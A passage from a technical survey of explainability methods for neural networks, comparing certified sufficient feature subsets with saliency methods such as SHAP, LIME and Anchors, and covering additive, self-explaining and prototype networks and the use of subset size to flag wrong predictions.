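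Labbaf and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The table gives averages per explanation.

| Explanation | Features not fixed to one value | Conditions in the formula | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal subset | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Minimal subset, widened to ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
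| Space Explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

The Space Explanations were the fastest to compute, but they are hard to read because they contain 51 inequalities, many of which may combine several features. Removing every unnecessary inequality reduced the average to 6.4 and took about 8 seconds. For an MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, most versions of the method gave formulas with 209 inequalities, and one gave more than 67,000. Simplifying the 209-inequality formulas did not finish within the two-hour limit for 50 images.

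Interpolation does not guarantee a large region either. One version always returned a formula that fixed every feature at its original value. On the heart attack network, the regions found by interpolation and by widening ranges overlapped, but neither contained the other.

A user can make the result easier to read by letting only two features, such as age and cholesterol, vary. The resulting formula can closely follow the boundary between high and low risk, but it applies only to patients who match the original patient exactly on the other 11 features.

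Because a Space Explanation needs only one solver call, adding input features increases its running time relatively little. When Labbaf and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 10 × 10 pixels to 50 × 50, the time for VeriX rose steeply, while the time for their method stayed fairly stable. Adding hidden layers, however, slowed their method more than VeriX. They attribute this to their general-purpose solver, which lacks the optimizations that neural network verifiers use.

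## How saliency maps and sampled subsets compare

The most widely used explanation methods do not need a verifier. Some score every feature, while others return a subset, as the certified methods do, but test it on selected inputs instead of proving it sufficient. The small network with inputs x1, x2 and x3 is simple enough for comparing these methods by hand. At (1,1,1) it predicts class A by a margin of 1.5, and its minimal sufficient subsets over the full range are {1} and {2,3}.

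### Methods that score every feature

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes when a feature moves slightly. At (1,1,1) the gradient is 1 for every feature, so the map scores all three equally. A gradient describes the network only near the input, and this network behaves differently once x2 + x3 falls below 1.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, look further. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline b, such as an all-black image, to the explained input x. It averages the gradient along the way:

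score of feature i = (x_i − b_i) × average gradient for feature i between b and x

From the baseline (0,0,0), the ReLU is inactive for the first half of the path, so features 2 and 3 have an average gradient of 0.5. The scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their sum, 2, is the difference between the margin at the input (1.5) and at the baseline (−0.5). From the baseline (0.5,0.5,0.5), the ReLU is active along the whole path, so all three features score 0.5 and are tied again.

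LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box, using only its outputs. In *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues describe a large class of such methods as first altering the input, then building an interpretable summary of the results. LIME's summary is a linear model, fitted with more weight on altered inputs close to the original, and its coefficients are the scores. Sampling only near (1,1,1) recovers the gradient, while sampling the whole range evenly with equal weights gives coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

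SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The features are the members, and the value v(S) of a set S is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random. For an input with m features, the score of feature i is

sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × ( v(S and i) − v(S) ).

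Feature i's score is the average change in v when i joins the fixed features, taken over every order in which the features could be fixed. In the small network, with free features uniform between 0 and 1, fixing x2 raises the average margin by 1/3 if x3 is still free and by 1/2 if x3 is already fixed. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so feature 2's score is the average, 5/12.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
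|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0.5,0.5,0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, whole range | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, applied to the margin | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Feature 1 ranks first in three of the five rows, which is reasonable because it is the only feature that is sufficient alone. But a reader could not work out from any row that {2,3} is sufficient and {2} is not. Turning scores into a subset requires a cutoff, and no cutoff applied to any row selects features 2 and 3 without feature 1.

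### Methods that return a subset

Anchors, from the team that developed LIME, returns a rule that fixes some of the features. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early description of the method, defines the precision of a rule as the probability that the model makes the same decision on a random input that satisfies it. Anchors estimates the precision from samples, so its requirement has a second probability in it:

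P( precision ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The default threshold τ is 0.95. Among the rules that pass, Anchors looks for the one with the largest coverage (*MAnchors*, 2025), which is the share of inputs to which a rule applies.

A subset can have high precision without being sufficient. In the small network, {2} has a precision of 87.5% under uniform sampling (the figure from the previous section), so it fails at the default threshold. If B's score were 0.3 instead of 0.5, its precision would be 95.5% and {2} would pass, even though the decision would still change at (0,1,0).

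SIS (sufficient input subsets), which Carter and colleagues published in 2019, masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduces the model's confidence least. It then restores features in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold. Masking replaces a feature with a neutral value, such as its average, so SIS tests each candidate subset at a single point. With a mask of 0.5, feature 2 alone preserves the small network's decision, because A scores 1 at (0.5,1,0.5).

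### How often the subsets are sufficient

A verifier can check such a subset with the same kind of query it uses in its own search. Bassan and colleagues ran this check on 100 images per dataset, alongside their 2025 test of neuron merging. Each entry gives the share of subsets that were sufficient and the average time per image.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% / 0.56 s | 3% / 1.2 s | 17% / 0.14 s |
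| SIS | 22% / 323 s | 0% / 554 s | 6% / 95 s |
| Verified deletion | 100% / 208 s | 100% / 1,838 s | 100% / 23,504 s |
| Verified search with merging | 100% / 122 s | 100% / 1,181 s | 100% / 10,235 s |

Every subset the verified methods return is sufficient by construction. Anchors was about 200 times faster than the merging method on MNIST and about 70,000 times faster on GTSRB. On MNIST, SIS was slower than both verified searches, and most of the subsets it returned were still not sufficient.

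The free pixels in this test could change by only 0.01, or 0.001 on CIFAR-10, so the counterexamples were almost identical to the original images and can't be dismissed as random static. However, the team chose such a small radius for CIFAR-10 because that network was fragile. If the team counted subsets as insufficient when the verifier only failed to prove them sufficient, the true sufficiency rates for Anchors and SIS would also be somewhat higher. The comparison also leaves out subset size, so a method that always returned the whole image would score 100%.

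Random tests miss these counterexamples because random changes tend to cancel out. Suppose an image has a margin of 2, and each of 784 free pixels can raise or lower the margin by up to 0.01. Changing every pixel to lower the margin as much as possible reduces it by 7.84 and flips the decision. If the pixels instead move independently and uniformly at random, their total effect has a standard deviation of only 0.16. A drop of 2 is more than 12 standard deviations away, so no realistic number of samples would include one.

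Bassan and colleagues also compared their explanations with the traffic sign outlines in GTSRB. On average, 93% of the pixels in their explanations lay on the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. They take this as evidence that their explanations focus better on the object. But GTSRB images are cropped closely around the sign, so randomly chosen pixels would often land on it too. A faithful explanation of a network that relied on the background would also score low on this measure.

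### Earlier audits

The first tests of this kind used models easier to analyze than large neural networks. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked LIME and Anchors on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Free features could take any value. LIME needs a target size, so they gave it the size of a minimal subset they had already computed for the same input.

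| Dataset | Inputs | LIME: not sufficient | Anchors: not sufficient | Average size, Anchors | Average size, minimal subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

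Anchors did well on the lending data, probably because one or two features usually determine that model's decision. On the German credit data, it typically returned two features, but guaranteeing the decision required nine.

Ignatiev and colleagues concede that these failures are "not surprising", since both methods explore only the neighborhood of an input. One of their examples is harder to excuse because the counterexample is a real animal from the dataset, not an impossible input. A model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

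Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, tested Anchors in the same year on its own measure, precision. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, with about 25 neurons per layer. Such a network translates into a Boolean formula. The precision of a rule is then

(inputs that satisfy the rule and get the same class) / (all inputs that satisfy the rule),

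and a program called a model counter can estimate both numbers.

Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99 for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The precision found by counting differed from the reported precision by an average of 0.13 for lending, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.34 for income. The gaps were 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20 when the count covered only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

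Two things weaken this result. The count treats every combination of feature values as equally likely, whereas precision depends on the distribution the user samples from, so part of the gap may come from the difference in distributions. The counter's formal guarantee is also loose, putting each count within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with 80% probability, though Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which the observed error was about 4%.

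### Whether the tests are fair

Defenders of Anchors can reply that it was never meant to guarantee worst-case sufficiency. Its definition uses a probability under some distribution, and the probabilistic guarantees in the previous section relax sufficiency in a similar way. Its rules can therefore meet their stated precision even with a 3% success rate on CIFAR-10.

However, its developers described the rules in a way that invites the stricter reading. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* quotes their statement that changes to the other features "do not matter", and argues that such a claim should pass a sufficiency check. The title *Nothing Else Matters* also invites the stricter reading. These tests don't undermine an anchor understood as a statistical claim, but a user who takes the wording literally will usually be wrong.

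A method can fail the strict test without choosing features arbitrarily. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) listed all the minimal sufficient subsets for decisions on two datasets and counted how often each feature appeared in them. Anchors and SHAP mostly picked the common features, but in more than 2,000 cases Anchors picked none of them. The exact method was also faster for these simple classifiers. Anchors took 1.6 seconds per input, and SHAP took almost 100 seconds.

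### The dispute over Shapley values

In a series of papers that began in 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argued that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient subset, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones, and that relevant features can score zero.

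Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features, each 0 or 1:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

At (1,1) the output is 1, and it stays 1 for any value of x2. Feature 1 is therefore sufficient on its own, and feature 2 is irrelevant. But SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 0.25.

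The average output over all four inputs is 0.75. Fixing x1 first raises it to 1, a gain of 0.25. If x2 is already fixed, the average output is 1.25, and fixing x1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25, so the average effect of fixing x1 is 0. Fixing x2 first raises the average output by 0.5, and fixing it after x1 changes nothing, so its average effect is 0.25.

To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked every non-constant Boolean function of four variables at all 16 inputs. They report the percentage of functions with at least one problem. The percentage of individual decisions with a problem, which can be calculated from their counts, is much lower.

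| Problem | Functions affected | Decisions affected |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, and both scores have the same sign | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

(The rankings ignore the sign of the scores.)

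*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables. Most real classifiers are not Boolean functions, so *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines two decision trees published by others. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 20% of possible inputs to a tree for medical diagnosis and 17% of possible inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For five larger decision diagrams, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the inputs tested.

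None of these models is a neural network, because exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for large networks. The SHAP tool estimates them. Marques-Silva and Huang also report that their experiments suggest "little to no correlation" between its estimates and the exact values, which would be a separate problem.

The main defence of Shapley values is that they measure something different from relevance. A Shapley value measures how far fixing a feature moves the average output, and in the two-feature example, fixing x2 moves it from 0.75 to 1.25. Relevance concerns whether a feature helps to guarantee one particular decision. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that an irrelevant feature plays no part in keeping or changing the decision, since no minimal sufficient or contrastive subset contains it.

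They also test Shapley values against their supporters' claims. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0. In the example, x2 has no influence on the prediction at (1,1) but scores 0.25. However, the axiom behind that claim covers only features that never affect the average output, whichever other features are fixed, and x2 does affect it when x1 is free.

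The defence seems right about the mathematics, but the critics seem right about how people use the scores. Someone who asks what a decision depended on wants to know about that particular decision. If the model in the example were assessing a loan, telling the applicant that x2 was the main factor would lead them to change something that could not have altered the result.

### Repairing the scores

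The critics now think the problem comes from v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features, and they keep the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes the choice of v as the only cause.

*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes one repair that replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the original and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, feature 1 then scores 0.5 and feature 2 scores 0, as they should.

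This repair is incomplete. In Marques-Silva and Huang's main example, the model has four features and outputs 1 only if x1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At (0,0,0,0) the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient subset is {2,3,4}, so feature 1 is irrelevant. SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0.17 and each of the others −0.12. Replacing the output with a match indicator swaps 0 and 1 here, so every score changes sign but not size, and feature 1 still has the largest absolute score.

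A stronger repair sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and to 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always scores 0, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. In the four-feature example the scores become 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. In the small network from earlier sections they are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

For a neural network, however, computing each value of this v takes a verifier query, and an exact calculation needs v for every subset. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that its new functions are at least as hard to compute as the ones they replace. It also proposes simple changes to the SHAP tool that achieve some of the desired properties. Marques-Silva (2026) presents a successor called nuSHAP in the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

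### Formal feature attribution and EVA

Formal feature attribution, which Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey proposed in 2023, scores a feature by the share of all minimal sufficient subsets that contain it. The score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and it does not depend on a traversal order. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* lists their work among the alternatives to SHAP.

Formal feature attribution can still hide large differences between features. All three features of the small network score 50%, because each belongs to one of its two minimal subsets. The 784-input network from earlier also has two minimal subsets, {1} and the other 783 features, so every feature scores 50% even though x1 is sufficient alone. For the same network, the Shapley repair based on sufficiency gives x1 a score of 783/784. Computing formal feature attribution exactly also requires a complete list of minimal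 subsets, which is impractical for most image classifiers.

EVA, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, produces a saliency map from a verifier's bounds. It first computes an upper bound on how much any other class's output could exceed the predicted class's output within the perturbation region. Then it fixes one feature, or one patch of an image, and recalculates the bound. The saliency score of that feature or patch is the amount by which the bound falls.

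In the small network, B's best lead over the full range is 0.5. Fixing x1 turns it into a deficit of 0.5, and fixing x2 or x3 alone leaves it at 0.5. With exact bounds, EVA's scores are therefore 1, 0 and 0. EVA separates feature 1 more sharply than the other methods in this section because it considers the worst case instead of an average. The zeros are misleading, though, because features 2 and 3 are sufficient together and EVA measures each feature alone.

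EVA does not guarantee that its top-scoring features are sufficient. For large networks, it also replaces some of the proven bounds with estimates from samples. Boumazouza and colleagues object that such hybrids of formal and statistical methods often lose the mathematical properties of a formal explanation.

### What saliency methods offer

A gradient map is much faster to compute than a certified subset. It takes one backward pass, or about as long as running the network a few times, whereas certified subsets took more than an hour per image on CNN-7, the largest network that has them so far. Gradients are available for almost any network, including language models thousands of times larger than CNN-7. LIME, SHAP and Anchors do not need the weights, so they can explain a model that its owner offers only as an online service, whereas a verifier needs the complete network.

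Scores can also show degrees of importance that a subset leaves out. In the network that adds up 16 votes, SHAP gives every vote the same score, which describes the network more accurately than a minimal subset of eight votes does.

Saliency maps have the drawback that users must judge their quality by experiment. Boumazouza and colleagues mention μ-Fidelity, one of several measures for this. A certified subset needs no such experiment to establish that it is sufficient for the network's decision.

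Saliency scores can also set the order in which a verified search considers input features. On MNIST, Bassan and colleagues obtained subsets averaging 153 pixels with a simple sensitivity order, 176 with a Shapley value order and 231 with numerical order.

A verifier can also correct a heuristic explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues check the explanation with one query. If it is not sufficient, they run the deletion algorithm, trying to delete the features outside the explanation first to keep as much of the original as possible. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation keeps the absence of milk and fins, drops hair and teeth, and adds that the animal has a backbone and a tail but no legs or feathers. A repair took less than half a second on average on four of the five datasets, and 8.3 seconds on the German credit data.

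## Networks designed or trained to give small certified subsets

The searches described so far work on networks that have already been trained. Developers can instead make a network's decisions easier to explain with proof by restricting its structure or changing how they train it.

### Neural additive models

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs:

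score = β + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_n(x_n)

With two classes, the model predicts class 1 if the score is at least 0. People usually interpret such a model by plotting each f_i as a curve. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, 2026) use the model's structure to find minimum sufficient subsets, a task that can take exponentially many queries for an ordinary network.

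Suppose the model predicts class 1. Since the features do not interact, each has a worst-case loss that does not depend on the others:

loss of feature i = f_i(x_i) − lowest value of f_i in the perturbation region

A subset is sufficient exactly when the losses of the free features add up to no more than the score. Here is an example with β = −0.4 and a score of 1.6:

| Feature | Output at the input | Lowest output | Loss |
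|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 |

Freeing features in order of increasing loss uses 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.4 of the available 1.6. Freeing feature 4 as well would exceed the limit, so it stays fixed, and {4} is sufficient because the other three features can all be freed. A deletion search that started with feature 4 would free it and have only 0.1 left, too little to free any other feature. It would return {1,2,3}, which is minimal but three times as large.

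Freeing the features with the smallest losses first always gives a minimum subset. No other k features have a smaller total loss than the k with the smallest losses, so if those k can't all be freed together, no other k can.

With two classes, Boumazouza and colleagues use the same order in FAME, but they calculate the losses from a linear bound, which can overstate them. In an additive model, the losses add up exactly.

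### Sorting the features without exact losses

Finding the lowest point of f_i can be hard in theory even though it has only one input. Bassan and colleagues prove this by packing all the variables of a logical formula into the binary digits of a single number. Their algorithm avoids computing exact losses, because it only needs to know which are larger:

1. For each feature, calculate a rough lower and upper limit on the lowest value of f_i.
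2. Ask the verifier whether f_i always stays at or above the midpoint of those limits. If so, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit. Otherwise it becomes the new upper limit.
3. Repeat until the ranges for different features no longer overlap, then sort the features by loss.
4. Use binary search to find how many features, starting with the largest loss, must be fixed to make the subset sufficient.

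(The published pseudocode sorts the losses in ascending order, but step 4 only works if the largest come first.)

The first two steps can run in parallel for all features, and each query involves only one small network. The number of queries per feature grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the initial range to the gap between neighboring losses. In practice, three queries per feature were often enough, partly because a counterexample from the verifier tends to lie near the lowest point and so gives a tighter limit than the midpoint would.

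Nearly equal losses take longer to separate. In a test without these shortcuts on two almost identical one-feature networks, sorting took 8 seconds when the networks' outputs differed by 0.1 and 37 seconds when they differed by 0.0000001.

Only step 4 queries the whole model, and it takes about five queries for 23 features, while plain deletion takes 23. On an unsorted list, binary search would still find a sufficient subset, but it might include features that could be left free.

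### Results on tabular data

Bassan and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets: breast cancer diagnoses with 30 features, credit decisions with 20, and home equity loan applications (HELOC) with 23. They used α,β-CROWN as the verifier and explained 50 decisions per dataset, with a limit of 600 seconds each. Each entry gives the average subset size and time.

| Method | Breast cancer | Credit | HELOC |
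|---|---|---|---|
| Additive algorithm | 4.0 / 36 s | 3.8 / 133 s | 5.6 / 318 s |
| Deletion, numerical order | 16.6 / 635 s | 12.4 / 474 s | 15.6 / 146 s |
| Deletion, sensitivity order | 16.3 / 637 s | 3.8 / 408 s | 9.5 / 250 s |

The additive algorithm was much faster on two datasets, but on HELOC it was slower than both versions of deletion. The paper claims faster explanations in general without mentioning this exception. On the breast cancer data, both versions of deletion took longer on average than the time limit, so many searches probably stopped with untested features still fixed. The difference between 4 and 16 features therefore does not measure how much larger a minimal subset from a finished search is than the minimum.

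On the credit data, deleting features in order of sensitivity left 3.82 features on average, close to the minimum of 3.76. Sensitivity scores don't account for interactions between features, but an additive model has none, so a good score for each feature alone gives a good order.

The perturbation region for breast cancer was much smaller, with ε = 0.01 on normalized inputs instead of 0.5. At ε = 0.5, its minimum subsets grew to 9.8 features on average and took 146 seconds to find.

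Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds per explanation, but α,β-CROWN could confirm only 31% of the resulting subsets as sufficient on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. The sampled subsets were smaller on average than the minimum ones, which would be impossible if they were all sufficient. Sampling can miss a dip that changes the decision, even on a one-dimensional curve.

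### What additive models cannot represent

An additive model cannot represent interactions between features. Suppose a classifier should output class 1 when two yes-or-no features match and class 0 when they differ. For any additive score s,

s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0).

The left side would have to be at least 0 and the right side below 0, so no additive model can make these four decisions. This is a serious restriction for images, where the meaning of a pixel depends on the pixels around it. The paper tests the models only on tabular data and does not compare their accuracy (97%, 95% and 69%) with that of unrestricted networks.

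Having more than two classes also complicates the search for a minimum subset. The lead over any one rival is still a sum of one-feature functions, so the algorithm can find a minimum subset that rules out that rival. Bassan and colleagues also propose handling all rivals together by subtracting the highest rival score, but a maximum of several sums is generally not a sum of one-feature functions. There may also be no single order of features that is correct for every rival. In the FAME example with two rivals, feature 1 used the least of one rival's budget and the most of the other's.

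Checking a subset is easy for monotonic networks, in which raising an input never lowers the score. The worst case is when every free feature takes its lowest value, as in the three-input network from earlier sections. Finding a minimum subset for these networks remains difficult, according to Bassan and colleagues.

### Networks that output their own explanation

Sufficient subset training (SST) puts few restrictions on the network's structure and adds a second output that selects the explanation. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025), this output contains a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features with a value of at least 0.5 form the subset.

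During training, the network first processes the original input, then a second version in which only the selected features keep their values. Training minimizes

prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss.

The prediction loss penalizes wrong answers. The faithfulness loss penalizes a different answer on the altered input, and the size loss is the sum of all the numbers in the explanation output. Without the size loss, the network could keep the faithfulness loss low by selecting every feature. A larger weight ξ on the size loss gives smaller subsets, but they preserve the decision less often.

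In the altered input, the unselected features can take a constant value, random values, or values from an adversarial attack. The attack version comes closest to the strict definition of sufficiency because it searches for the worst change within ε. The table shows its results on three image datasets with ε = 0.12.

| Dataset | Network | Features in subset | Subsets that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy (points) | Training time compared with standard |
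|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 | 5.8 times |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 | 6.6 times |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 | 3.9 times |

After training, the network produces an explanation with each prediction, so explaining takes almost no extra time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Anchors took 119 seconds per image and SIS took 262. Anchors withstood the attack more often there (89%), but its subsets contained 20% of the features. Both methods explained ordinarily trained networks, so the comparison reflects differences in training as well as in explanation method.

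The MNIST subsets contain about 11 pixels, far fewer than the certified subsets in earlier sections. But training against attacks also makes the network more robust, and a robust network may keep its decision whichever 11 pixels it selects. Comparing these subsets with random pixels, or with no fixed pixels, would help separate the effect of pixel selection from that of robustness.

### Why the output still needs a verifier

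The explanation output is a prediction about the network's own behavior, and training makes it correct more often but does not guarantee it. The attack found a counterexample for roughly one in ten CIFAR-10 images and one in five ImageNet images.

The other subsets have not been proven sufficient, since an attack can fail even when a counterexample exists. The MNIST attack took ten steps of 0.01 from a random starting point, so it could move each pixel by at most 0.1 in a region up to 0.24 wide. It often could not reach the edge farthest from its starting point, where the worst case might lie.

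Results for Anchors give another reason for caution. On MNIST, 97.5% of its subsets withstood this attack at ε = 0.12, while only 25% were sufficient at ε = 0.01 in the verifier test described earlier. The two tests used different networks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a region 12 times as wide would normally produce more failures.

The subsets also depend on the kind of change used in training. When the unselected MNIST pixels were turned black instead of changing by up to 0.12, the subsets from attack training preserved the decision only 12% of the time. Training with black pixels raised this to 97%, but the subsets grew to 24% of the image.

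For text, Bassan and colleagues trained the language model BERT with the two weaker kinds of replacement. On IMDB film reviews, the subsets contained 29% of the text and preserved the decision in 98% of cases when a neutral mask token replaced the other words, compared with 50% and 96% when random words did. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Neither test involved searching for the replacement most likely to change the decision.

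A verifier could check and repair these subsets, as it does with other heuristic explanations. This would be practical for the small MNIST network, but no one has reported certified subsets for networks as large as the ImageNet ones.

### Adversarial training and explanation size

Training for robustness can shrink certified subsets even when the network does not output an explanation. Wu and colleagues used VeriX+ to compare two versions of the same MNIST network, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced the average subset from 177 pixels to 128 for correctly classified, unaltered images. It also reduced subset sizes for misclassified images and for images that an attacker had altered.

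Wu and colleagues suggest that the network learns which pixels carry the important information. A simpler explanation is that a robust network loses less of its margin when a pixel changes, so more pixels can be free before the decision could change. In the additive example, halving every loss would reduce the total to 1.45, below the score of 1.6, so no feature would have to stay fixed.

The comparison may understate the benefit because it leaves out images for which the empty subset is sufficient, and adversarial training should make those more common. However, the comparison covers only one small architecture. Training that makes robustness proofs easier does not guarantee short explanations, since those for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 still contained 72% of the pixels.

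Sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, should give smaller certified subsets when the zeros disconnect whole input features, because a feature with no effect on the scores can never belong to a minimal subset. Zeros deeper in the network don't necessarily shrink the subset, though they may make it easier to verify.

### Explanations built from prototypes

Prototype networks classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. In ProtoPNet, the best-known design, an encoder turns the image into a grid of patches, each represented by a list of numbers. The network compares these patches with its prototypes, which are patches from training images, and records the highest similarity for each prototype. The class scores are weighted sums of these similarities.

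ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing the few prototypes most similar to the input. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use an example with two kinds of penguin to show that such explanations can mislead.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
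| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Royal wins 115 to 47, and the top prototype is the royal beak. But if the first two similarities rose to 6 and 7, emperor would win 137 to 115, even though the royal beak would still be the top prototype.

Their alternative adds prototypes in order of similarity until the stated values guarantee the decision. Two are enough here. If the royal beak scores 8, the emperor neck patch scores 3 and every other prototype scores between 0 and 3, royal wins by at least 14. The second prototype is evidence for the losing class, but the explanation must include it because its score caps the other evidence against royal.

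Soria and colleagues can also use geometry to bound the similarities that an explanation leaves out. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch's distance from the second must be between 4 and 6. These bounds come from simple arithmetic, so the method needs no verifier.

Many newer prototype networks measure similarity by the cosine of an angle. One minus the cosine does not obey this distance rule, but the angle itself does, so Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) use the angle in *Beyond L₂*. For example, if a patch is 20 degrees from one prototype and the two prototypes are 90 degrees apart, the patch is between 70 and 110 degrees from the second, so its cosine similarity to the second lies between −0.34 and 0.34. The paper also extends the method to several other designs and computes explanations for trained image classifiers.

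These explanations fix similarities inside the network instead of input features. The guarantee covers every image with the stated similarities, however different its pixels are, so it needs no ε. The proof starts from the encoder's output, so it does not establish which pixel changes preserve those similarities. If a tiny change to the image alters one of them, such as the similarity to a particular beak, the explanation no longer applies.

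## What certified subsets have been used for

Most papers on certified subsets measure how small the subsets are and how long they take to compute. A few also use the subsets to detect untrustworthy predictions or to explain the decisions of systems that control vehicles and robots.

### Flagging wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

Networks are often confident when they are wrong, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the size of a VeriX+ subset is a better sign of error than confidence. The table gives average subset sizes in pixels, with ε = 0.05, for the two fully connected MNIST networks compared in the previous section. It again leaves out images for which the empty subset is sufficient.

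| Images | Normal training: correct | Normal training: wrong | Adversarial training: correct | Adversarial training: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 177 | 399 | 128 | 311 |
| Altered by an attacker | 466 | 562 | 299 | 536 |

On ordinary images, wrong predictions needed more than twice as many fixed pixels as correct ones. This is probably because wrong predictions often have small margins, as the image lies near the boundary between two classes, and a smaller margin lets fewer pixels vary before the decision can change. For example, suppose each free pixel can lower the margin by at most 0.01, and these effects add up. With a margin of 6, 599 of the 784 pixels can be free and 185 stay fixed. With a margin of 2, only 199 can be free and 585 stay fixed.

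In this simplified case, the size of the subset gives no information beyond the margin. But images also differ in how much each pixel can affect the margin. If each pixel could lower it by 0.03, even a margin of 6 would allow only 199 free pixels. Unlike confidence, which depends only on the scores, subset size depends on both the margin and the network's sensitivity to changes.

A large subset is a sign that a decision is fragile, but not necessarily that it is wrong. With normal training, correct predictions on attacked images needed more fixed pixels (466) than wrong predictions on ordinary images (399).

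Wu and colleagues tested whether subset size helps detect errors, using 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions for each of MNIST and GTSRB. They found it competitive with their baseline, the probability that the network assigns to its chosen class. They then trained a nearest-neighbor classifier, which compares each new case with similar known ones, on both measures. It distinguished correct from wrong predictions with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, compared with 50% for guessing. These results do not show how much subset size added to the baseline.

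Errors are also much rarer in practice than in this test. Suppose a network gets 60 of every 1,000 images wrong, roughly the rate for the fully connected MNIST network, and the detector is 82% accurate on both errors and correct predictions. It would flag 49 of the 60 errors, along with 169 correct predictions, so fewer than one in four warnings would identify an actual error.

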